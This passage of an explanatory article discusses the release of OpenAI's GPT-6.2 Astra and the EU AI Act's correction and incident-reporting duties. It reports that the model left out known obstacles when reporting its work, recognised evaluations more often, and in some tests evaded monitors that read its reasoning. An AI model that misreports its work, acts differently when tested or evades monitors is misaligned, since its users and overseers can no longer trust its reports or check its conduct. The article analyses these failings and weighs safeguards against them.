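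The new version may have only part of the repair. OpenAI's system card, its published safety report, puts GPT-6.2 Astra close to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But the newer model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to passages thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This regression resembles one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, though it may be much milder, since leaving out an obstacle is not the same as lying about an action.

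GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The blogger thezvi argues that similar scores can hide a decline, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. This is a reason to be cautious about the scores, but it isn't evidence that the model behaves worse with customers.

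Whether OpenAI should have released GPT-6.2 depends on how often it fails to report an obstacle and how much users lose when it does. Disclosure is a reasonable response if omissions are rare and easy to spot. If they are common, OpenAI could add a check to the harness that compares the model's report with the log of what it did. OpenAI could also publish the failure rate at which it blocks a release, so that outsiders can tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI changed the standard.

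### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will limit how long developers of some AI systems can observe a problem before acting. Article 20 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. A provider that has reason to think such a system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", even before finding the cause. It must also inform the businesses that distribute or use the system. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and notify the authorities.

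These duties will apply from December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, but the Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models already apply. Developers of these models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall such models, and to fine developers that don't comply.
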